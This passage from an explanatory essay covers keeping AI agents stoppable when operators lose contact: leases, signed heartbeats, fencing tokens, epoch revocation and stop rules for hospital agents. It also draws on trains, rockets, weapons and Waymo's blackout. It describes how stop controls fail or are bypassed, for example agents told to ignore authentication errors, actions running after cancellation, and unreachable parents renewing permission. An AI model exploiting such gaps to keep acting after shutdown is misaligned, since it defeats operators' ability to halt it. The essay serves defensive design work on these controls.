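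Sharma calculates exposure as the rate of actions multiplied by the delay between deciding on a rule and enforcing it. In the main example, a regulator halves the permitted dose of a children's cancer drug, and 5,000 AI systems each make 100 recommendations an hour. If a hospital network takes 14 days to apply the new limit, the systems make 168 million recommendations under the old rule. If the delay is 59 seconds, the longest wait Sharma allows for within a period, they make about 8,194. Not all of these recommendations would be wrong, since many patients would need less than the new limit anyway.

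To test the logic, Sharma described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program that explores every state the description allows. It found 324 distinct states, and the system permitted no forbidden action in any of them. The states covered both a working and a partitioned network, but the model had only one agent, three possible actions and a handful of rule versions. The result is evidence that the basic rule is coherent, but not much evidence about how it would work with many agents acting at once or whether a finished product would have bugs. Sharma also aims to enforce rules in under a millisecond, but nobody has yet measured this on real hardware.

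Sharma's formula shows why a lease that is safe for a person may be too long for a program. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) notes that a person making one request a second can make 60 in the minute after losing permission, while a program making 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin therefore proposes making the agent ask for permission again after every *n* actions, so that it can take at most *n* more once the operators withdraw permission, whatever its speed. In a simulation of a fast agent, a 60-second lease allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions and a limit of 50 actions allowed 50. These numbers follow directly from the definitions, so the simulation does little more than confirm the arithmetic.

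An action limit never expires, so an agent that has used 40 of its 50 actions could wait a week and then take the other ten. It makes sense to combine it with a time limit. Each server in the hospital group makes about 60 entries in ten minutes, so a lease that ends after ten minutes or 60 entries, whichever comes first, would hardly affect normal work. If a fault made the agents write 100 times faster, a cut-off server would stop after 60 entries instead of making about 6,000 in ten minutes. Parakhin notes that agents with separate allowances can still do more damage together, since the limit applies to each permission separately.

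Deochake builds the lease into the credentials that agents present to other systems. Many agents use access tokens that last 15 to 60 minutes, so sub-agents can keep working long after the operators shut down their parent agent. In Deochake's design, the parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each sub-agent has to attach a recent one to every request. The system receiving the request checks the signature with a stored key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, without contacting another system. It accepts heartbeats from the current ten-second period and the three before it. Once the parent stops, its last heartbeat expires within 40 seconds, plus any clock error, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

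In a test with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Deochake killed the parent while the others were working. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the remaining agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for nearly an hour. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent was instructed to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The tools rejected all ten of its calls, whereas 20 calls went through when only software guardrails were in place. These were small tests on a single workstation, but they show the benefit of having something other than the agent check the lease.

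Losing scattered heartbeats does little harm. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate requests to be refused. But 40 seconds without any heartbeats freezes every healthy agent, so a 45-second router restart would freeze them all. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but then stopping an agent can take until those heartbeats run out.

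How well the scheme works in a partition also depends on where the parent runs. If the hospital group's heartbeats come from the control centre, a broken link cuts them off, and the records system refuses the agents within about 40 seconds. If the parent runs on a server inside the hospital, it can keep signing heartbeats throughout the outage and the operators can't reach it to stop it, so it needs its own lease from outside.

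### What a lease assumes

A lease depends first on the service that renews it, because anyone who takes over that service can keep the agents running indefinitely. In Deochake's design, someone who steals the parent's signing key can forge heartbeats, and the operators then need a working network to tell other systems to reject the key. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

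An automatic renewal service may also keep renewing every lease after the operators lose access to their control centre, as Facebook's engineers lost access to their data centres. One remedy is to have the service stop unless a person approves it at the start of each eight-hour shift. The approval and lease periods add up, so with ten-minute leases the system could run for a little over eight hours and ten minutes after the operators lose access, in the worst case.

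The renewal service is also a single point of failure. *Leases*, a post on the blog emptysqua.re, makes this point about the file server in the 1989 paper. If the hospital group's only renewal machine breaks down, all 40 servers halt within about ten minutes. Extra machines help, but they have to act together. If any one of three machines could renew a lease alone, one stranded on the hospital's side of a network break would keep renewing leases after the operators had stopped the other two. Requiring two of the three for every renewal lets the operators end all renewals by reaching and stopping any two.

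The second assumption is that the clock on the holder's machine is correct. Gray and Cheriton point out that a fast clock only causes extra renewals, while a slow one lets the holder use a lease that has expired by the server's clock. Ordinary drift is too small to matter here, but a clock that has stopped or been turned back removes the limit altogether. Deochake found that when the checking system's clock was 30 seconds behind, agents could continue for 70 seconds instead of 40. A server can avoid some of these problems by counting elapsed time instead of reading the date, but a customer with full control of the machine may be able to interfere with either.

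Finally, the check must be impossible to skip. An agent that checks its own lease may have a bug or have been modified, and operators tired of unnecessary halts may be tempted to make the check fail open, as browser makers did. A check in the inference server is harder for an agent to avoid, but the server's administrator can still remove it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that even a perfect check does not stop work that an agent has already handed to another system, such as a queued message or a scheduled job.

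## Blocking the actions of a system that cannot be reached

A lease works only if the machine that holds it stops on time. Operators can also have the agents' requests refused by the records system or payment service they act on, which works even if the agents keep running. Engineers call this fencing. They developed it for clusters, groups of machines that share a job, where one machine that should have stopped can corrupt the whole group's data.

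### Split-brain and quorum

Suppose two database servers share a disk, one active and one on standby. If the link between them breaks, the standby stops receiving heartbeats and takes over. The active server is still working, so both write to the disk and overwrite each other's changes. This failure, in which each side of a partition operates as if it were the only active one, is called split-brain.

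The usual remedy is a majority quorum, which lets machines act only while they can reach more than half of the cluster, counting themselves. In a cluster of five, at most one side of a network break can have the three members needed to act. A cluster of four may split evenly, leaving neither side able to act, so engineers prefer an odd number.

The hospital group could place one voting machine at each of its four hospitals and a fifth at the control centre. A hospital that loses contact with all the others has only one of the five votes, so its agents must stop. But if the break isolates the control centre, the four hospitals have a majority and their agents carry on without the operators. A quorum ensures that only one side is in charge, but the operators may be on the other side. Making the control centre's vote compulsory would solve that, but the quorum would then work like a lease.

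A quorum also relies on the outvoted machines to stop themselves. Cluster engineers often don't count on this, so they have the majority cut off an unreachable machine before taking over its work. The majority may switch off the machine's power remotely or tell the shared storage to refuse its requests. If the network break also blocks that command, the majority can't confirm that the machine has been cut off, and carefully configured cluster software won't take over its work.

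A watchdog timer, a circuit in the server that counts down and resets the machine at zero, works without a command. Software on the machine keeps restarting the countdown, but only while it can reach a majority of the cluster. With a ten-second watchdog, a machine resets about ten seconds after it loses contact with the majority, even if its operating system has frozen. The other machines wait slightly longer than that before taking over. But the reset machine starts up again, so the model has to stay off until the machine has rejoined the majority.

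### Tokens 33 and 34

In a critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis database, Kleppmann (2016) explains why even a perfect lock service can't protect a file on its own. Client 1 obtains a lease on the file, and the lock service gives it the number 33. Client 1 freezes, perhaps because its programming language has paused it to clear memory, which occasionally takes minutes. The lease runs out, and client 2 obtains a new one with the number 34 and writes to the file. Then client 1 resumes where it left off and sends its own write.

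If the storage server accepts the write numbered 33, it may destroy client 2's work. A server that checks the numbers rejects that write because it has already processed one numbered 34. These numbers are called fencing tokens, and the lock service has to increase them each time it grants the lock. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* calls the case without fencing tokens split-brain too, although a pause can cause it without any break in the network.

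Having client 1 check its lease just before writing doesn't help, because the client can freeze between the check and the write. A write sent while the lease is valid can also arrive after the lease has expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. The storage server has to do the checking because it is the last place the write can be refused.

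The same problem can break the stop bound for leases, which assumed that halting takes a known time. If a hospital server checked its lease and then froze for an hour, it could still make an entry when it resumed, even if the lease had expired. A check in the records system would catch that entry.

A majority vote does not remove the need for tokens either. Redlock grants a lock to a client that obtains it on most of five servers. In one of Kleppmann's examples, client 1 obtains the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires there early, and client 2 obtains it on C, D and E. Both clients have now obtained the lock from a majority. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the conclusions. Kleppmann accepts approximate locks where a failure means a duplicate email, but not where it could mean "the wrong dose of a drug administered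 to a patient".

Fencing tokens are now common in such software. Hazelcast issues them with its locks, and etcd, another coordination system, provides two programs that demonstrate the fault and the fix.

To use this scheme for a shutdown, operators have to raise the minimum token number themselves. The storage server rejects token 33 only because it has already received 34, so it would have accepted client 1's late write if that had arrived before client 2's. In a shutdown, there is no client 2 to send a higher token. If the hospital agents' permission has the number 33, the control centre would tell the records system to refuse anything below 34.

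That works in a partial partition where the control centre can reach the records system but not the model servers. In the hospital example, the records system is on the agents' side of the break, so the command to raise the minimum can't get through, and neither can a stop order. Somebody at the hospital could enter the new number by hand. Otherwise the records system needs an expiry rule under which it accepts number 33 for ten minutes at a time and only the control centre can extend the period. This is a lease enforced by the resource, as in Deochake's design, so a frozen agent can't prolong it.

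### Stop controls in agent software

An agent's unfinished work makes fencing harder. Suppose the agents at one hospital site write one entry a second, and each entry waits in a queue for five minutes before it reaches the records system. When the agents stop, 300 entries are still in the queue. If the program that delivers them logs in with its own account, the records system accepts them all because that account is valid. The records system can block them only if each entry carries the agent's permission number through the queue.

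Developers usually build agents with frameworks, ready-made software that includes controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In most of these cases, the action was running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt.

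Approval controls had a similar fault. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action beforehand, while the sixth, CrewAI, only asks for feedback afterwards. When an agent planned several actions for the same step, all five frameworks paused one for approval while carrying out another, so the other action had already happened by the time the person could reject the plan.

Khan also ran four language models through LangGraph on three tasks that tended to produce such plans. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from 0 of 300 with DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. Those models are old, and the tasks were the ones most likely to trigger the fault. On an independent benchmark of customer-service work, models mostly took their consequential actions one at a time. The fault is probably much less common in everyday use, but only because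 of how the models plan.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release every action before a tool performs it. It refuses actions from a cancelled run, repeats of an action it has already released, and anything a person has rejected. It holds other actions that need approval until somebody decides. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none went ahead during the pause. In a separate test, it released all 20 legitimate writes, adding about a millisecond to each.

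The tools have to refuse to act if they can't reach SoundGate. Khan tested this by not starting SoundGate, and then by killing it mid-session, and the tools refused both times. After a restart, SoundGate used its log to refuse a repeat of an action it had released before the crash.

SoundGate can't check a tool that a developer forgets to connect to it. Khan therefore adds operating-system rules that let tools make network connections only to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails instead of acting unchecked. SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it.

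As with Deochake's heartbeats, the effect of a partition depends on where SoundGate runs. If it ran at the control centre, it would be out of the agents' reach, and every action would stop as soon as the link broke. If it ran inside the hospital, it would keep releasing routine actions unless it had a lease of its own.

### When every part of a shutdown succeeds

Agents also hand work to other companies' systems, which no single gate controls. Zhu and Wang give an example in which every step of an ordinary shutdown succeeds and the agent's work still takes effect. Two projects, A and B, share a worker program on a remote server. An agent working for A puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. When the operators shut A down, they receive confirmation that the task is cancelled, they revoke the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. But the queue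 had already accepted the message, so the remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action.

Deleting the shared worker would keep A's leftover work from continuing under B's permission, but it would also stop B's legitimate work.

Zhu and Wang solve this by giving each original grant of authority a number, called an epoch. Everything derived from the grant, including sub-agents, credentials, timers and queued messages, carries a record of the grant and epoch it relies on. To shut A down, the operators permanently mark its epoch as retired in a central ledger. After that, nobody can use the old epoch to issue or widen a permission.

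Tasks that already have permission can still take actions at this point. Each provider therefore has to install its own fence, after which it refuses every request that relies on the retired epoch. It also issues a receipt for each such request it accepted before the fence. Each provider uses the order of its own log to determine which requests came before the fence, so different companies' clocks don't have to agree.

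Messages in transit need separate treatment because two accurate reports of empty queues can miss them. Provider P may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and provider Q may report that its incoming queue is empty just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang give every handover a unique identifier and freeze the list of those sent under the old epoch at the moment of shutdown. Exactly one of three things must then happen to each handover on the list: a known system accepts it, a fence refuses it, or an enforced deadline expires. Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because a lost message and a duplicate could leave the total unchanged.

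The shared worker can continue for B if B's grant alone is sufficient. It has to switch to that grant explicitly, for the same remaining operation and with no wider powers. If the work needed both grants, the worker has to stop.

At the end, a verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every provider has a fence, and the evidence accounts for all work and messages under the retired epoch.
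- Not quiescent: there is evidence of something still live, such as an open task or an unanswered message.
- Indeterminate: nothing is known to be live, but evidence is missing or contradictory.

The verdict can stay indeterminate for as long as a partition lasts, and Zhu and Wang don't let any timeout change it to quiescent. They accept an expired lease as evidence that a piece of work has ended, provided the clock is trustworthy and the lease also covers anything that work started. But a lease on the agents can't replace the fence at the provider, and the order to install that fence has to reach the provider.

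Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases for a local program, with a separate process acting as the worker. In the main comparison, the worker had already scheduled an action before the operators intervened. The action went through in both trials of cancellation alone and in the one trial of retiring the epoch without a fence. Retiring the epoch and installing a fence blocked it in both trials. Since the action and its timing were the same in every trial, the fence must have blocked it. Two further trials showed that the fence survived a restart and stopped a process that was working from out-of-date information.

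All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 altered records. Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints in the altered records, so the checker had to find the errors in the events themselves.

These tests are good evidence that the logic is consistent, but they involved no outside provider, and the actions were only entries in a log. A real deployment would need every provider to support the fence and report honestly on its own queue. An unregistered service could still act, and if a service offers no way to check or block its work, the verdict is indeterminate. A quiescent verdict does not undo anything that happened before the fences were in place.

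### Working out which agents lose permission

Before operators can fence off a grant, they need to know which agents depend on it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat permissions as a network that starts from one or more trusted sources, with a link wherever one agent delegates to another. An agent keeps its permission as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a source. If *G* is the network and *e* is the link that somebody withdraws, the agents that lose permission are

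reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a source can reach.

Suppose a pharmacy agent and a discharge agent both delegate to a note-checking agent, which delegates to a translation agent. If the pharmacy agent withdraws its delegation, the note-checking and translation agents keep their permissions because the path through the discharge agent remains. A simpler system that cancels everything downstream would stop both agents unnecessarily.

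Withdrawing both delegations should stop those two agents. But software that evaluates each withdrawal separately finds that neither removes either agent, so it leaves both running. In random networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases that Liu and colleagues sampled. This matters in an emergency, when operators are likely to withdraw many permissions at once.

Another test replayed 1,960 withdrawals of permission from test runs in LangGraph. Cancelling everything downstream gave the right answer for 35.7% of them, and cancelling only within one organisation did so for 49%. The second method failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost permission. VERA's answers were always right because its formula defines the right answer in this test.

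With VERA, a system can use signed records it already holds to check a withdrawal of permission, without asking a central service. This is useful during a partition, but the check covers only withdrawals that have reached the system, and Liu and colleagues leave delivery to other software. Their method also doesn't handle messages that an agent sent before losing permission. Zhu and Wang add a way to handle those messages.

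### Stops built into local hardware

Some stops can work without a wide-area link because the detector and the switch are in the same building. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a product that controls agents' access requests, monitors what they do, and contains threats "from an isolated hardware security layer in milliseconds". The hardware is apparently NVIDIA's BlueField, a processor that handles a server's network traffic separately from its main chips. An agent that took over the server's operating system would therefore not automatically control the hardware that can isolate it.

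Sentry came out in October 2026, a few weeks after the *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), a reference design that combines software and hardware controls. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), that design confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave. NVIDIA also puts BlueField-4 chips in every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. In principle, the chips in the storage systems could block an agent's requests even if the chip beside the model failed.

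When agents make one entry a second, a stop that takes milliseconds would usually prevent the next entry. But a local monitor can only act on what it can detect. It can detect an agent breaking out of its sandbox, whereas the hospital's agents write to the right records with valid credentials. Their only fault is confusing milligrams with micrograms, which the supplier discovers on the other side of the network cut. To catch that error locally, the hospital would need to check the doses themselves, such as against a maximum for each drug.

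A manual switch at each site is a cheaper local stop, but staff need the authority to use it.

### Who may order a stop

That authority is often unclear. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person was entitled to give the permission. The hospital group would have to decide in advance whether a night manager may stop the agents without asking the control centre.

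The software also has to check that an order is genuine. VERA accepts an order to withdraw a delegation only if the organisation that made the delegation has signed the order. In the LangGraph tests, it rejected all 500 attempts by unauthorised signers. During a partition, a signed order from the supplier can't reach the hospital. The hospital can still refuse the agents' requests to the records system, because it owns that system and doesn't need anyone's signature to refuse them.

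SoundGate checks each approval or rejection with a secret key. Khan points out that this doesn't protect against a dishonest keyholder or a stolen key. If the approver is absent, the action waits indefinitely. Khan therefore tested a timer that rejects the action after a deadline, and a later approval could not reverse the rejection.

Requiring several people to sign makes a single rogue insider less dangerous. Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 1% chance of being rogue and is reachable 90% of the time, all independently.

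| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders are rogue to force a stop | Chance that too few are reachable to order one | Refusals that would block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 120 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 in 5 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from three of the five key holders seems a reasonable compromise while the network is working, because requiring all five would let a single rogue holder keep a dangerous system running by refusing to sign. But this assumes that each holder can be reached independently, and a network partition can cut off several at once. If a hospital loses its link and only one key holder works there, nobody can stop the agents at that hospital under any rule that requires two or more signatures.

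The group can use different rules for stopping and restarting agents. An unnecessary stop does less harm here than an improper restart, so one senior person on site could be allowed to stop that site's agents, while restarting them could require three of the five key holders. A rogue insider could then disrupt one hospital but couldn't bring back a withdrawn model alone.

If the group wants several signatures even for a stop, the key holders can sign in advance. Each hospital would keep a sealed order for its records system to refuse permission number 33. Two staff members could open the order and use it during an outage. A thief could use it only to stop the agents. When the group restarted the agents under number 34, the key holders would have to sign a new order.

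## What a system should do when contact is lost

A sealed order helps only if somebody at the hospital knows that the model is faulty. In most outages nobody there knows of a fault, and usually there isn't one. The servers still need a rule for what to do once their lease runs out. The rule so far has been to stop, but for some machines stopping is more dangerous than continuing to run.

### Safe states

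Neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 requires a system's safe state to be "off". IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safe state as one in which the equipment poses no unacceptable risk. A note to the definition adds that some equipment is in a safe state only while it is continuously controlled. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. It also allows for "emergency operation", in which a damaged vehicle keeps working until it can reach a safe state.

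A fail-safe design goes into a state where the danger is acceptably low when something fails. In a lift, springs press the brakes shut unless an electric current holds them open, so a power cut stops the car. A fail-operational design keeps delivering an essential function after a failure. Airliners need this for their flight controls because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. They carry several flight computers, so if one breaks down, the others take over.

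Fail-closed (refusing an action whose check can't finish) and fail-open (allowing it) are narrower terms, and neither implies that the result is safe. A hospital pharmacy lock that stays shut when its card reader loses contact with the server is fail-closed. It keeps thieves out, but it could trap the pharmacist in a fire. Lock makers call this kind of lock "fail-secure" and use "fail-safe" for one that unlocks, even though unlocking could let thieves in. The usual solution is a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside.

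An inference server that halts when its lease expires is fail-closed too, but it is fail-safe only if the ward can work safely without it. Halting does little harm if nurses can go back to typing their own notes, but it removes a protection if the model has also become the only thing checking prescriptions for allergies.

### Systems that carry on or strike back

In some military systems, lost contact is a reason to act. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that a strike on Moscow could not prevent retaliation. By most accounts, the leadership had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff failed, officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack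 has destroyed the government.

These arrangements are meant to deter attack, since an enemy gains little by cutting the link if the missiles are launched anyway. But contact can be lost for many reasons besides an attack, and nobody can take back a launch made in error. Both designs leave the final step to people on the spot.

Smaller weapons now keep operating when they lose contact. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of Russia's V2U, a munition that continues to operate when jamming cuts off radio control. Jamming is a standard defence against drones, so a munition that stopped operating when jammed would be easy to defeat.

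### Trains, drones and rockets

Civil engineers have mostly chosen rules between these extremes, and the rules differ because the vehicles do.

On European lines with radio signalling, a control centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. If no valid message arrives for a set time, typically tens of seconds, the computer on the train usually applies the brakes. The specification lets each railway choose the time and the reaction, including no reaction at all. Even then, the computer stops the train before the end of its authority.

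Braking makes sense because a stationary train is close to a safe state, as the signalling keeps other trains off its stretch of track. The train may also have missed a message shortening its movement authority because something is blocking the line ahead. Where engineers know that a stretch has no radio coverage, the control centre can tell the train in advance to suspend the braking timer. A train on fire in a tunnel should instead keep moving, because passengers are safer outside the tunnel than stopped in it. European regulations therefore require passenger trains built for long tunnels to be able to keep running for 15 minutes with a fire on board.

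A drone that loses its control link follows a lost-link routine, which its operators load before take-off. It may climb to a set height, fly to a chosen point, circle while it waits for the link to return, and then land. In the United States, it can also transmit transponder code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that the link is lost. It is more important that everybody knows the routine beforehand than that the routine is clever, because controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way only if they know where the drone will go.

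The routine for lost contact can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as programmed. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

For rockets, the safe state is usually destruction. Range safety officers used to track a launch on radar and send a radio command to destroy the rocket if it strayed towards people. That required tracking stations and transmitters along the route, and a person had only seconds to decide. On newer rockets, onboard computers make the decision. Before launch, engineers load rules for where the rocket may be and how it may move. The computers check its measured position and movement against these rules and trigger the destruct system if it breaks one. SpaceX's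 Falcon 9 first flew with such a system as its primary destruct system in February 2017.

Onboard termination doesn't require a link, but it still depends on the system stopping quickly. When SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, much longer than SpaceX expected. That delay would be the halting time *h* in the bound on stopping time under a lease. Designers can easily assume *h* is small without testing it.

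The rocket rule also works because a rocket can measure what makes it dangerous. The hospital's servers have no way to check whether the model is confusing milligrams with micrograms. They can only measure how long they have been out of contact, which is much weaker evidence of danger.

### Weapons that lose contact

US policy on autonomous weapons used to contain an explicit rule for lost contact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguished autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It required designers to ensure that, if communications are degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform "does not autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator has not already selected.

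Under this clause, a drone could finish an attack that its operator had ordered before the jamming began, but it couldn't start looking for another target. Three senior officials could approve a weapon that didn't comply with the clause.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the earlier version, drops the clause but probably keeps much of its effect. It lets semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would generally need the review.

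The 2023 directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commanders intend. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. When the link is down, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area is new. He reads the requirement as ruling out weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

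The 2023 version is weaker on another point. Under the 2012 version, a supervised autonomous weapon defending a base or vehicle could skip senior review only if people were in the same place and could shut it down by hand. As Scharre notes, the 2023 version allows them to supervise it remotely over a network. Yet it still defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in before it does unacceptable damage, even after a failure, and it counts jamming and degraded communications as failures. A remote operator can't step in over a jammed link, so to meet the definition, such a weapon presumably needs a time limit or someone nearby who can shut it down.

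The directive also accounts for what is lost by stopping. Its glossary says that minimising failures does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

These rules may change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly and asked what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or limited the use of human judgement.

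### Robotaxis in a San Francisco blackout

Hoodline (2025) reports that a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark over the same area. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in uncertain cases, a car could stop and request confirmation of its choice from a remote worker.

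Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement that CleanTechnica reprinted as *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). The outage also made many of the cars ask for confirmation at about the same time. The requests piled up, so answers came late and cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on. Even a low failure rate can cause trouble at this scale. If one crossing in a hundred had ended in a long wait, cars would have blocked about 70 lanes or junctions.

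Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile phone service and cut the cars off from the remote workers. Waymo later said the cause was a backlog. From the car's side, the two are much the same, because it gets no answer in either case.

A backlog can also grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute but receive 30. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. A company that plans its staffing as if cars will need help independently will have far too few people when one event causes them all to need it at once.

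A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if remote assistance handles each car separately.

At a later city hearing, officials said that at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed the hotline for emergency crews, so they had to wait to report blocked roads. The city and Waymo agreed that they relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled vehicles.

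During the San Francisco blackout, police and fire crews directed traffic by hand at major junctions and Waymo suspended its service, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The company ordered its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb is much safer than one stopped in a junction. But the order to park depended on a working link, and it might not have arrived if an earthquake had brought down the phone network along with the power. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

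Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded with a software update to let the cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, along with better emergency procedures and training for emergency crews. The update moves authority from the remote worker to the car, which should mean fewer blocked roads but also fewer human checks on the car's judgement.

Engineers usually call a robotaxi's safe state a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Many of the stranded cars did well by that measure, since a stationary car with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hit anyone. But the measure doesn't include the harm to patients when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

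### When to halt

The choice between stopping and carrying on can be set out as an argument:

1. During a cut, a system has to follow a rule that its operators chose beforehand, because they can't send it a new one.
2. The operators should choose whichever rule has the lower expected loss.
3. If the system ought to be stopped, each hour it runs does *H* more harm than halting it would.
4. If the system is sound, each hour of halting loses *D*.
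5. Given that contact is lost, the chance that the system ought to be stopped is *q*.

Running therefore has an expected cost of *qH* an hour, and halting costs (1 − *q*)*D*. The system should halt when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, which is the same as *q* > *D*/(*H* + *D*).

Suppose halting sound agents costs a hospital $20,000 an hour in extra staff time and delays, while letting faulty ones write to patients' records does $5 million of harm an hour. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Halting is the better choice if the chance that the agents are faulty is above a threshold of 20,000 ÷ 5,020,000, or about 0.4%.

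If the chance of a serious fault, *q*, is 0.1% on an ordinary day, running costs an expected $5,000 an hour and halting about $20,000, so the agents should keep running. But a cut may be evidence of a fault. An attacker may have caused it, an agent may have changed the network settings, or one bad update may have broken both the router and the model. If a cut is ten times more likely when there is a serious fault than when there isn't, the odds of a fault rise from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, which makes *q* about 1%. Running then costs an expected $49,600 an hour and halting about $19,800, so the agents should halt. Halting becomes the better choice once a cut is about four times more likely when there is a fault.

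The length of the cut also matters. Suppose a cut is only twice as likely when something is wrong, so *q* is 0.2% and the agents continue. If four-hour cuts make up one in ten accidental cuts, but half of those that happen when something is wrong, then a cut that lasts four hours is ten times as likely when something is wrong, and the agents should halt. A rule can therefore let a system continue at first and stop it later, even if no new message arrives.

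The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Expected loss counts a small chance of a disaster the same as a certain small loss of the same average size, but many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, especially an irreversible one, so they would halt at a lower *q*. The fourth premise requires *D* to include every danger that halting creates. Waymo's cars waited at junctions as if a few minutes' delay did almost no harm. If stopping the agents also removed allergy warnings and so raised *D* to $200,000 an hour, the threshold would be 3.8%, and the agents should keep running at a *q* of 1%.

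No hospital knows *q* or *H* to within a factor of two. An estimate of *H* that is ten times too high would lower the threshold from 3.8% to 0.4%. The calculation is still useful when its two sides differ greatly, as they do both for a program that can change thousands of prescriptions and for one that only sorts appointment letters.

### The jamming objection

If a system halts whenever it loses contact, anyone who can jam the link can switch it off. A criminal could stop a hospital's agents without breaking into any computer, and could do it when the hospital is busiest. Sharma, whose design for medical AI halts after 60 seconds without contact, accepts that an attacker could use jamming to stop every agent in an area. Sharma suggests having several routes to the authority that renews permission, and a spare authority in another region, but concedes that this reduces the risk without removing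 it. Sharma's list of threats gives the remaining risk a rating of low, which seems optimistic for a hospital with only one cable.

The objection also means that a cut is weaker evidence that something is wrong with the system. Suppose the link has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour if something is wrong and a 0.1% chance if the system is sound, which gives the tenfold ratio used above. Now suppose criminals who want the hospital offline cut the link in another 0.3% of hours, whatever the state of the system. The chances become 1.3% and 0.4%, a ratio of only 3.25. That is below the fourfold ratio needed to justify stopping, so the agents should carry on.

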